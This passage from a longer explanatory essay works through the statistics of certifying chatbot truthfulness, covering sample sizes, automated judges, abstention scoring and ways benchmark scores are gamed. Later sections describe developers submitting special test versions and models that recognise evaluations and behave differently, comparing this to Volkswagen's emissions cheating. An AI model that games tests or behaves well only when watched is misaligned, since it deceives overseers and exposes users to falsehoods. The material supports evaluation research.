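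On these assumptions, 99.9 per cent of the negligent falsehoods would never lead to a complaint, mostly because users wouldn't notice them. Evans and colleagues thought that automatic evaluation might eventually be cheap enough to cover every statement. At a tenth of a cent per answer, checking all 12 billion would cost $12 million a week, or about $620 million a year. A developer could run such checks on its own records. An independent adjudicator would need access to the private conversations of more than a billion people, unless it designed software for the developer to run that reported only suspected falsehoods.

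## 2024 to 2026: how many answers a certifier must check

A certifier can check a random sample of a chatbot's answers before release and use the result to estimate how often the system is likely to state falsehoods. If the standard demands a very low rate, the sample has to be large. Software can mark large samples cheaply, but its error rate is usually higher than the falsehood rate such a standard would allow. The arithmetic is the same whether the standard counts all falsehoods or only negligent ones. Numbers without a source are invented for illustration or calculated from the invented ones.

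### Claims, answers or conversations

A standard that allows one error in 1,000 has to specify whether it means 1,000 claims, answers or conversations. Suppose that each claim by the railway's chatbot has a 0.1 per cent chance of being false, and that a long answer about a journey contains 20 claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 claims are true is:

0.999^20 = 0.980

About 2 per cent of the answers therefore contain a falsehood, 20 times the rate per claim. About 18 per cent of conversations with ten such answers contain at least one falsehood, since the chance of none is 0.999^200, or 0.82. To keep the rate per answer below 1 in 1,000, the chatbot could get at most about one claim in 20,000 wrong.

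But errors often occur together. If the chatbot goes wrong only by misreading the whole timetable, all 20 claims in an affected answer will be false, and only 0.1 per cent of answers will contain a falsehood. The rate per answer could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2 per cent, so the certifier has to measure it rather than calculate it from the rate per claim.

Measuring errors per claim rewards a developer for padding answers with obvious truths. Measuring errors per answer avoids this but treats an answer with one false claim among 20 the same as one that is wrong throughout. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues count a response to a request such as "write a biography" as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, but say it would be natural to consider how many. A certifier could base its limit on the error rate per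 answer and also publish the rate per claim.

### A test that allows no falsehoods

The simplest test is to check a fixed number of answers and fail the system if any of them is false. Suppose that the limit is one false answer in 1,000. A system exactly at the limit gives *n* answers in a row without a falsehood with probability 0.999^*n*. The certifier wants this to happen at most 5 per cent of the time:

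0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2.9957 / 0.0010005 = 2,994.2

The certifier therefore has to check 2,995 answers. Dividing 3 by the limit gives roughly this number, so a limit ten times stricter needs a sample about ten times larger. Evans and colleagues want minimum standards to rise over time, which would make testing more expensive.

This test gives 95 per cent confidence, which means that a system at or above the limit passes at most 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that 95 per cent of certified systems are good enough. Suppose 100 systems apply, 90 exactly at the limit and ten that are ten times better. On average, 4.5 of the 90 and 7.4 of the ten will pass, so 38 per cent of the certificates will go to systems that should have failed.

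The test also often fails systems that are within the limit. A system with half the permitted rate of false answers passes with probability 0.9995^2,995, or about 22 per cent. To pass 90 per cent of the time, a system would have to give no more than about one false answer in 28,000.

A certifier can make the test fairer by allowing a few falsehoods and checking more answers. Each of these plans passes a system at the limit no more than about 5 per cent of the time:

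| Falsehoods allowed | Answers to check | Pass rate at half the limit | Pass rate at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57 per cent | over 99 per cent |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 82 per cent | almost 100 per cent |

At five minutes per answer, the first plan takes about 250 hours of checking and the last about 1,620. The first plan is efficient if most applicants are far better than the limit. If many are only somewhat better, it will reject most of them more or less at random, and they will probably apply again.

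### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company, saying an investigation had found that its accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces their patients' data. The company agreed to make accurate disclosures about its products.

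With 0.99999 in place of 0.999, the zero-falsehood calculation shows that the claim would have needed 299,572 checked summaries with no severe errors. With one severe error, it would have needed about 474,000. Checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take one person about 14 years of full-time work.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces had recently announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, which was enough for such a test. If the advertised rate was exactly 1 in 100,000 summaries, about 54 of them contained a severe error. If it was exactly 1 in 100,000 claims, and each summary made 20 independent claims, about 1,080 did. Either way, the company could hardly have measured the rate from complaints, because hospital staff would have had to notice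 and report almost every error.

Fierce Healthcare reports that Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 per cent. This is the same figure as its "severe" rate, written differently. A hospital would have needed definitions of "critical" and "severe" to know whether the two rates measured the same thing.

### When software marks the answers

Nobody wants to pay people to check 300,000 summaries, so a certifier will be tempted to use an automated judge, which is usually another language model that marks each answer true or false. Two numbers describe how good the judge is. Its sensitivity is the share of false answers that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of true answers that it flags by mistake. (Statisticians often use specificity, which is 100 per cent minus the false-alarm rate.)

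Take a judge with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, and a chatbot that is wrong once in 1,000 answers. Out of 100,000 answers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| True answers | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All answers | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 2.1 per cent of the answers, and 96 per cent of those flags are wrong. A certifier that counted every flag as a falsehood would report 21 times the true rate.

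If the certifier knows how often the judge errs, it can correct for this. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction by writing the flagged rate as a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

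true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example this is (0.02088 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), which is 0.001, the correct answer.

The certifier has to estimate the judge's error rates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends doing so from a calibration set, a collection of answers that people have already marked. Small errors in these estimates matter a lot when falsehoods are rare. If the true false-alarm rate is 2.0 per cent and the certifier estimates 2.1, the formula gives a falsehood rate below zero. If the certifier estimates 1.9, the formula gives 0.21 per cent, twice the true figure. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, the certifier would need about 75,000 answers that people had confirmed as true, which is 25 times as many as people would need to check in the zero-falsehood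 test, which uses no software.

Researchers have run into this problem at much higher error rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often AI systems recommend items that aren't in the catalogue. For a film catalogue where specificity was estimated from only three labelled items, three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used software to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The software had wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs in the calibration set, so the correction was valid only if the software matched at least 3.2 per cent of all pairs. Below that, the researchers set the result to zero. A certifier that does the same should explain what the zero means, because customers would take it as a perfect score when it only means that the judge can't measure rates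 that low.

The judge's headline accuracy score can hide all this. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, tested 29 models on facts about his life and found that the best automated judges reached an F1 of 0.93 in identifying known hallucinations. F1 combines the share of falsehoods that a judge catches with the share of its flags that are right. The judge in the example would score 0.94 on a test set in which half the answers were false, but 0.08 on answers from a chatbot that is wrong once in 1,000 times.

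### Having people check the flags

A better plan is to have a software judge search for falsehoods and people check the answers it flags. People remove the false alarms, so only the judge's sensitivity still matters. With a sensitivity of 90 per cent, this process catches a falsehood in 0.09 per cent of answers from a system at the 0.1 per cent limit, so the zero-falsehood test needs 3,328 answers instead of 2,995. People check only the roughly 70 answers that the judge flags.

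This saves a lot of work, but it fails badly if the judge misses more than the certifier assumes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI agents that carry out transactions for customers and found that an automated judge caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of defect. If the certifier assumed a sensitivity of 90 per cent and the true sensitivity was 20 per cent, a system at the limit would pass about half the time instead of one time in 20. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate of flags from such a judge is almost no evidence of the true rate.

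Measuring sensitivity requires real falsehoods, which are rare in a good system. To collect 100 falsehoods from a chatbot that is wrong once in 1,000 answers, people would have to check about 100,000 answers. A certifier could plant false answers or take them from worse systems, but these may be easier to spot than the ones a good system gives.

The people checking the judge's verdicts should not know which answers it flagged, so the certifier has to mix in some that the judge passed. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges pulls people towards agreeing with it. People also make mistakes, as Lin and colleagues acknowledged about their own marking, and at a limit of 0.1 per cent even a few matter. A second person should therefore review every apparent falsehood before a company loses its certificate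 over it.

### Combining two sets of marks

If the certifier wants an estimate of the rate and not only a pass or fail, it can use prediction-powered inference. People mark a small random sample, and the judge marks both that sample and a much larger one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a refined version of the method, which in words is:

estimate = rate found by people + λ × (flagged rate in the large sample − flagged rate in the small sample)

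Suppose people check 1,000 answers from a weak chatbot and find that 5 per cent are false. The judge flags 6 per cent of the same answers, but 7 per cent of another 50,000, so the small sample was probably a little easier than usual. The certifier adds λ times this one-point difference to its estimate, which rises to 6 per cent with λ = 1 and to 5.5 per cent with λ = 0.5. It chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so λ is close to 0 when the judge's verdicts are only weakly related to the people's. A bad judge therefore does little harm to the estimate, though running it still uses some computing.

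The method saves more human work when more of the answers are false. With the same judge as before and no limit on how many answers it marks, the certifier needs 72 per cent fewer human checks for the same precision if 10 per cent of the answers are false, 27 per cent fewer if 1 per cent are, and only about 4 per cent fewer if 0.1 per cent are. The method is therefore useful for comparing mediocre chatbots, but nearly useless for certifying excellent ones unless the judge's false-alarm rate is far lower.

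Certifiers might prefer the older correction because, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, one calibration set can in principle serve for many systems if the judge is equally accurate on all of them. That assumption is risky when the judge and a system it marks come from the same developer, since they may share mistakes. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* checked for this and found almost no difference, with a net error of −0.041 on items from the judge's own vendor and −0.039 on the others. This is reassuring, but the check covered only one judge on one kind of task.

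### Choosing which answers to check

All of these numbers assume a random sample of independent answers from the system's real use. Certifiers will often have to depart from this.

Suppose that 90 per cent of the railway chatbot's questions are about train times, of which it gets 0.05 per cent wrong, and 10 per cent are about refunds, of which it gets 1 per cent wrong. Its overall rate is:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145 per cent

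A certifier that allows up to 0.2 per cent of answers to be false would be right to pass the system, although one in 100 of its refund answers is false. A random sample of 3,000 answers would include only about 300 on refunds. To fix this, the certifier can use a stratified sample, testing each subject separately and weighting the results by how often people ask about it. To also certify each subject to a limit of 0.1 per cent, it needs 2,995 answers on each.

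Obscure facts deserve a separate group in a certifier's sample. Kalai and colleagues show that when a model has only been trained to predict text, the share of arbitrary facts it gets wrong should be at least as large as the share that appear only once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should invent at least a fifth of the birthdays people ask for. Later training can teach it to decline instead, but a sample made up mostly of famous people would not show whether it had learned to do so.

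Answers in the same conversation also tend to be right or wrong together, because an early misunderstanding affects everything that follows. Suppose a certifier collects ten answers from each of 300 conversations, or 3,000 in all. Statisticians measure the similarity within a conversation on a scale where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that each conversation is either all right or all wrong. At 0.2, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8, so the 3,000 answers give about as much information as 1,070 independent ones. If none is false, the certifier can claim only that the rate of false answers is below roughly 0.28 per cent. Taking one answer from each of 2,995 conversations would avoid the problem.

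When answers come in groups, the certifier can resample whole groups to estimate the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this for comments on 82 papers. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew 82 papers at random, with repeats, redrew the judge's error rates to reflect the uncertainty from the small calibration set, and applied the correction. The middle 95 per cent of the results became the confidence interval. This method doesn't work if the sample contains no falsehoods, because every resample will also contain none.

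### Testing again, and testing later

A system exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing the zero-falsehood test. If its developer can apply ten times, with a fresh sample each time, it has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once. The certifier can count every attempt, including those at other certifiers, and divide the 5 per cent among them. With ten attempts at 0.5 per cent each, every test would need 5,296 answers.

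Changing the plan halfway has a similar effect. Suppose a system gives one false answer among the first 2,995, and the certifier switches to the plan that allows one false answer among about 4,740. Each plan alone passes a system whose rate of false answers is exactly at the limit 5 per cent of the time, but a certifier that always offers this second chance will pass it 7.6 per cent of the time. The certifier should therefore publish its plan before it sees any answers.

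A certificate can also go out of date without any change to the system. If travellers start asking about refunds during a strike, and refunds grow from 10 to 40 per cent of the questions, the railway chatbot's overall falsehood rate rises from 0.145 to 0.43 per cent. The certifier could watch for this by checking perhaps 500 real answers a month. Such a sample would almost certainly reveal a jump to 1 per cent, since the chance of seeing no falsehood would be under 1 per cent. Small changes are much harder to detect. A system exactly at a limit of 0.1 per cent produces at least one falsehood in 39 per cent of the monthly samples, and one at double the limit does so in 63 per cent, so the certifier would have to combine several months of samples before acting.

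### Scoring "I don't know"

A system can pass any of these tests by declining to answer, so the certifier has to decide how to treat abstentions. At the least, the certifier should count only real answers towards the 2,995. If a system abstains on 40 per cent of questions, reaching that number takes about 5,000 questions.

Most tests of AI make the opposite mistake and give abstentions no credit. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave nothing for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. When abstaining earns nothing, a guess can only help, so developers who train systems to do well on these benchmarks teach them to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question's instructions. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

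This penalty makes answering worthwhile exactly when the system's chance of being right is above *t*. If that chance is *p*, the expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. A wrong answer loses 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and 9 points at 0.9. It would lose 999 points at 0.999.

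Other researchers use different scales for the same rule. With *t* = 0.75:

| Version | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Kalai and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

Subtracting 0.75 from every score in the last row gives the middle row, and multiplying that by 4 gives the first.

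The rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose one chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions, gets 76 right and admits it doesn't know the rest, while another answers all 100 and gets 85 right. The second wins on accuracy, 85 to 76, but the first wins at *t* = 0.75, with 64 points to 40. Someone still has to choose *t*. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but consider this impractical because the harm differs between uses. A certifier for one narrow use, such as train times, is in a better position to set the penalty.

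### Whether models follow the rule

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models obey such instructions. In the main experiments, 12 versions of small, fully open models answered short factual questions under the 2026 wording. At a target of 0.75, all 12 scored worse than a system that always abstained. Moon then added a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", which raised average abstention at that target from 20 to 91 per cent. But with this line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the format and hardly at all to the target.

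A certifier that saw only the 91 per cent might have concluded that the models were careful. Moon recommends also reporting whether decisions change with the target and which questions the models choose to answer. The definition of an abstention matters too. Under the original wording, the main automated grader counted as abstentions 7.7 per cent of replies whose first sentence didn't declare one, and 12.7 per cent whose first sentence did.

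Larger models may do better. Moon writes that Kalai and colleagues reported in 2026 that four leading models abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Training can also help. Moon trained one small model to follow targets, and it beat constant abstention at a target it had not seen in training, but another model given the same training did not.

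The developer can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct, adjusted these estimates using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers above the target. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 left answers to 46, 17 and 4 per cent of the questions. This method clearly scored better than the instruction to abstain at 0.5, but the differences at the higher targets were small.

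### Guarantees from conformal methods

Conformal methods go a step further and choose the cutoff so that a limit on errors holds by mathematical proof, whatever model produced the answers. Suppose that the railway wants at most one question in 1,000 to receive a false answer. It collects 9,999 questions with known answers and records the chatbot's confidence in each reply. For any cutoff, it counts the false replies above it, *k*, and then picks the lowest cutoff that satisfies:

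(*k* + 1) / (9,999 + 1) ≤ 0.001

So *k* can be at most 9. The 1 is added in case the chatbot also gets the next traveller's question wrong. Once the cutoff is set, the chatbot answers only when its confidence is above it.

The guarantee limits false answers as a share of all questions, including those the chatbot declines. If the chatbot answers only one question in 100, up to a tenth of its answers could be false. The limit also holds only on average, across the calibration sets the railway might have collected and across subjects. An unlucky calibration set could produce a cutoff that lets the false-answer rate exceed the limit, and answers about refunds could be false much more often than the rest.

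The proof also needs the new questions to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that the order in which they arrived carries no information. Moon's experiment did not use a conformal cutoff, but it shows what can happen to a cutoff when the questions change. With a target of 0.75 and estimates adjusted on one set of trivia questions, the method scored worse than always abstaining on a second set, which included many obscure subjects. When the two sets were swapped, it was merely too cautious. Exchangeability also fails if a chatbot recognises the calibration questions as a test and answers them more carefully than it answers travellers' questions.

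## 2025 and 2026: passing the test without being truthful

All these sample sizes assume that a chatbot answers the certifier as it answers customers, and that only a truthful system can do well on the questions. Neither is certain. The questions may contain clues to the answers, or the model may have seen them in training. The developer may have entered many versions and reported the best one, or the model may have detected that it was being tested.

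### Answering without reading the question

TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark of popular misconceptions, was designed for free-form answers, but many researchers use a multiple-choice version because it is easier to mark. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) describes two rules that find many of the right answers without using the question. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, did this work during a Google DeepMind project.

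One rule eliminates any option that implies another, since only one option can be right. For "Can water be turned into wine?", one option was that Jesus had done it and another was that miracles allow it. If either were true, "Yes, water can be turned into wine" would also be true, so both must be wrong. The other rule picks the option that differs most from the others. In several of the answers about staring at your reflection in a lake, you fall in, drown or die, and in only one does nothing happen to you.

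On the 256 questions Turner examined, random guessing would get 22.4 per cent right. Always picking the odd one out got 73 per cent, and combining both rules could in theory reach 79.6 per cent, although he notes that a labelling error of his may have made this figure slightly too high. Google's Gemini scored 66.6 per cent when he had it apply them to the answer options without seeing the questions. GPT-4, which could read the questions, had scored 60 per cent at its release.

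Evans and Lin, who helped create the benchmark, responded with their colleague Chua in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025). They replaced the old options with one correct and one incorrect answer, similar in format and length where possible. They also checked whether models had been using the tricks. If the extra options had helped, capable models should have done better on the old version, but nearly all did better on the new one. They concluded that past results were probably valid, but recommended switching because future models might exploit the flaw.

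The comparison rules out heavy use of the tricks but not mild use. A guess between two options is right half the time, so a model could have used the tricks on the old version to raise its success on questions it didn't know from 22 per cent to nearly 50 and still have scored lower there than on the two-option version.

The new version also contained clues to the right answers. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the two options without seeing the question, and it succeeded 83 per cent of the time. Some of that success may come from real knowledge, because a model that knows mirrors don't cause bad luck doesn't need the question to reject an answer that says they do.

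In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that had no knowledge of the facts. It used only six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long the words are and how varied they are. The classifier identified the true answers with 68.9 per cent accuracy on the 790 pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most of its success came from negation, since 25 per cent of the true answers open with one, compared with 6 per cent of the false ones. The researchers note that this difference is partly natural, because "no" is often the right reply to a question about a myth.

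They then removed the pairs that helped the classifier most, which left 476 and lowered its accuracy to 52.2 per cent. Fourteen models ranked in a similar order on the smaller set (a rank correlation of 0.915). Other features of the remaining pairs could still give away the answers.

These findings show that a high score can't establish truthfulness by itself, and that repairing a test is hard even for the people who wrote it. They don't prove that a leading model has ever passed by using the shortcuts, and Chandak and colleagues note that a model that sees both the question and the options need not use them.

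The same weakness affects the automated judges that mark answers for certifiers. HaluEval is a widely used set of accurate and hallucinated answers for testing whether software can tell them apart. In its question-answering part, the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. According to an analysis by Mark Kurzeja and Turner, calling every answer longer than about 27 characters a hallucination is right 93.3 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5, which read the answers, was right 62.6 per cent of the time. Namjoo and colleagues found that a later benchmark, HaluBench, had copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from this part of HaluEval. A certifier that chose its judge by its score on such a benchmark might pick one that measures length.

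### Questions the model has met before

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions or their answers. It can happen without cheating, because TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, people discuss it online, and developers train their models on text from the internet. Evans, Chua and Lin think developers may also target TruthfulQA, or questions inspired by it, when they train models to be more truthful. Namjoo and colleagues could not fully separate contamination from ability in the models they tested, and their cleaned set has the same problem because all its questions come from the public set.

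Suppose that a chatbot gets one answer in 100 wrong, but has memorised the answers to 99 per cent of the certifier's questions. It would then be wrong only once in 10,000 answers in the test, and would pass the zero-falsehood test for a limit of one in 1,000 about 74 per cent of the time. Without the memorised answers it would practically never pass. Checking more answers from the same set would make the certifier more confident in the wrong result.

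Training on similar questions can also raise a model's score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena or Arena, a public ranking in which people type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They trained a model with different shares of data from the site. Raising the share from 0 to 70 per cent lifted the model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that the benchmark was a fixed set of 500 items marked by an AI, so the result didn't show what would happen in the ranking itself. That objection should not reassure certifiers, because many of them would use a fixed set of questions marked by an AI.

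### The best of 27 versions

Singh and colleagues also found that some developers entered many unreleased versions of a model in the Arena and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

Choosing the best of many results rewards luck, just as allowing repeated applications for a certificate does. To measure how much, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. If that is a 95 per cent interval, the highest score among 27 identical models would on average be about 20 points above their true level.

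Arena replied that the two margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can pick the highest score benefits from this noise. Arena had a better argument about the size of the benefit. It estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would add only about 11 points, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had simulated larger gains, but they give about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena pointed out that such numbers depend on how much variation the simulation assumes.

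Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered models in Arena. Cohere began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of its models to users less often than competitors' models.

The public benefits if a developer builds 27 chatbots and releases the one that actually states the fewest falsehoods. The certifier only has to make sure that the score on the certificate isn't the one used to choose the chatbot. Arena moved in this direction by promising that, if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Fresh tests don't reveal how the rejected versions scored, though. Willison, a software developer who covers AI on his blog, complained that Arena's first reply ignored these hidden scores, which would have helped people judge how well each company builds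 models. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a company may test at once, perhaps to three.

### A special version for the ranking

Meta entered a different model in the public ranking from the one most people could use. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the ranked version gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and then tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd.

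Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the *Financial Times* that the results were "fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

The ranking measures what people like, and longer answers with more formatting are not truer. A truthfulness test would reward different tricks. A developer could enter a version that says "I don't know" whenever it is slightly unsure, get the certificate, and then sell a version that answers more often. A basic condition of any certificate is that the developer sells the version that passed, and the Llama 4 case shows that a large company may not treat this as obvious.

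### Recognising the test

Meta's staff had to build a special version. A model might achieve the same effect by itself if it can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently in each. Tests are often easy to recognize, for instance because the questions are unusually tidy or the situation is contrived.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental OpenAI training run. They measured it from the model's written reasoning, so they would miss cases where the model recognised a test without writing this down. The tests looked for covert misbehaviour, not false answers to ordinary questions, so the figures can't be used to estimate how much a truthfulness score would change.

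The effect of evaluation awareness probably depends on why a system states falsehoods. If the railway's chatbot has an old timetable, recognising the test won't give it the right train times, although it might decline to answer more often. The hat seller exaggerates because exaggeration sells hats, and it could stop while the certifier is watching. Evaluation awareness is therefore the biggest problem for tests that look for lies like the hat seller's.

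Carmakers have done this deliberately. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and switched the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They all had valid certificates. The test procedure was public, so the engineers knew what the software had to look for. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose the problem by measuring exhaust on the road.

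Somebody at Volkswagen had to write the software that cheated on emissions tests, and investigators could look for it. A language model could learn to behave differently in tests as a side effect of training that rewards good test results, without its developers intending it or knowing about it.

### When a certificate does harm

A certificate that a system earned by these means is worse than useless if people rely on it. Suppose that 1,000 people each ask a chatbot one question, and that those who check the answer always find out the truth. In this invented example, the certificate makes the chatbot slightly better, because the developer fixed some faults to pass, but makes people much more trusting:

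| | Without a certificate | With a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 5 per cent | 4 per cent |
| People who act on the answer without checking | 20 per cent | 60 per cent |
| People misled | 10 | 24 |
| People who get a true answer and needn't check it | 190 | 576 |

The number of people misled is proportional to the share of false answers multiplied by the share of people who don't check. The share who don't check has tripled here, so the share of false answers would have to fall to a third of its old level, about 1.7 per cent, to keep the number misled at 10.

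In the last row, 386 more people got a true answer without having to check it, which is a reason not to condemn the certificate too quickly. That could be a good trade-off for train times, where a mistake means an hour's wait on a platform, and a terrible one for drug doses. The harm will be smaller than the table suggests if the people who stop checking are those with the least at stake.

A trial could test whether real users would respond this strongly to a certificate by showing people the same answers with and without one and counting how many check them. The participants would need to have something to lose, because people in an experiment may check less than they would before taking medicine.

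A certifier can also limit the damage by choosing the words on its label carefully, since "truthful" would overstate even a pass earned honestly. A label that states the measured error rate, the subjects tested and the date would give people less reason to stop checking than a plain seal of approval.

### What certifiers can do

Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training on them, but they may not stay secret after the first test. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it receives every question. Singh and colleagues describe this advantage in the Arena, where companies that host their own models can collect all the prompts those models receive, while others may have to request a 20 per cent share. The certifier could run the model itself if the developer is willing to hand it over. Otherwise, the certifier needs new questions for every test, and the zero-falsehood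 test takes almost 3,000.

Language models could write wrong answer options cheaply, but Chandak and colleagues found that this tends to introduce shortcuts. They trained a model on the answer options alone, without the questions. It scored 39 per cent on MMLU, a popular exam-style benchmark with four options per question, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On its successor MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo, the same method scored 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

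Keeping questions secret also makes their faults harder to find. Outsiders found the faults in TruthfulQA because they could read it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of private evaluators, which it defines as organisations that hide some or all of their evaluation process. A certifier could keep each set of questions secret while using it and publish it afterwards, so that critics can find faults before the certifier writes the next set. Questions go out of date in any case. Turner counted 19 among his 256 that gave no time period, including one asking when the most recent pandemic occurred.

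Dropping the multiple-choice options removes many of the clues. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which the model answers freely and a second model compares the reply with a reference answer. On a set of mathematics problems, they measured each method's agreement with a reliable rule-based marker, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A small model that compared replies with the reference answer scored 0.97, a much larger model without the reference answer scored 0.72, and multiple choice scored 0.26. Answer matching needs questions specific enough to have one right answer, so it suits factual questions better than long conversations. It also does not address memorised questions or evaluation awareness.

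Penalties can discourage special test versions. Arena could do little to Meta beyond publishing the evidence and testing the standard model, though this did embarrass the company. Arena's policy, updated in September 2025, is to list only generally available models. A certifier could withdraw the certificate, as Evans and colleagues suggested, provided that it can detect the swap and doesn't depend too heavily on the developer's fees. Developers also change their models after release without announcing it, so the contract would have to define which changes count as a different version. A rule against special versions can't catch a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, because the model tested is the same as the one sold.

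Unannounced tests deal with both problems better. The certifier's staff pose as ordinary customers and talk to the system on the shop's website. This works only after release, and only for products that anyone can use, so it would be difficult in a hospital. Large tests are also hard to hide, since 3,000 careful questions about ultraviolet light from a few new accounts don't look like normal shopping. Spreading the questions over many testers and several months would help, but would delay the result.

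Checking real conversations is the closest equivalent to measuring a car's exhaust on the road, because the system has no test to recognise and no prepared questions to memorise. But it takes more work, since the conversations contain private information and nobody has worked out the right answers in advance. The certifier also has to draw the sample itself, because a company that chose the records could leave out the embarrassing ones.

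A system may have a higher error rate in real use than in a test because customers ask harder questions, so the higher rate doesn't prove that the system behaved differently in the test. The certifier can separate the two explanations by putting real customer questions, used with the customers' consent, to the same system again in a test. If the system was wrong in 0.5 per cent of its answers to customers and 0.1 per cent of its test answers, 3,000 answers of each kind would contain about 15 falsehoods from real use and 3 from the test, a gap that chance would rarely produce. If the error rate in real use was only double the test rate, the certifier would expect 6 and 3, and could not tell that difference from chance.

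## 2025 and 2026: certifying honesty about beliefs

If the hat seller tells testers the truth and exaggerates to customers, it presumably knows which of its claims are false. A certifier that could find out what a system believes could certify its honesty by checking its statements against those beliefs.

Such a certificate would help most where evaluators can't check a model's statements against the facts. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a study published by the AI company Anthropic, that a model may know things people don't, or have private knowledge of its own goals. Evaluators may then have only the model's beliefs to compare its statements with.

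### The objections from 2021

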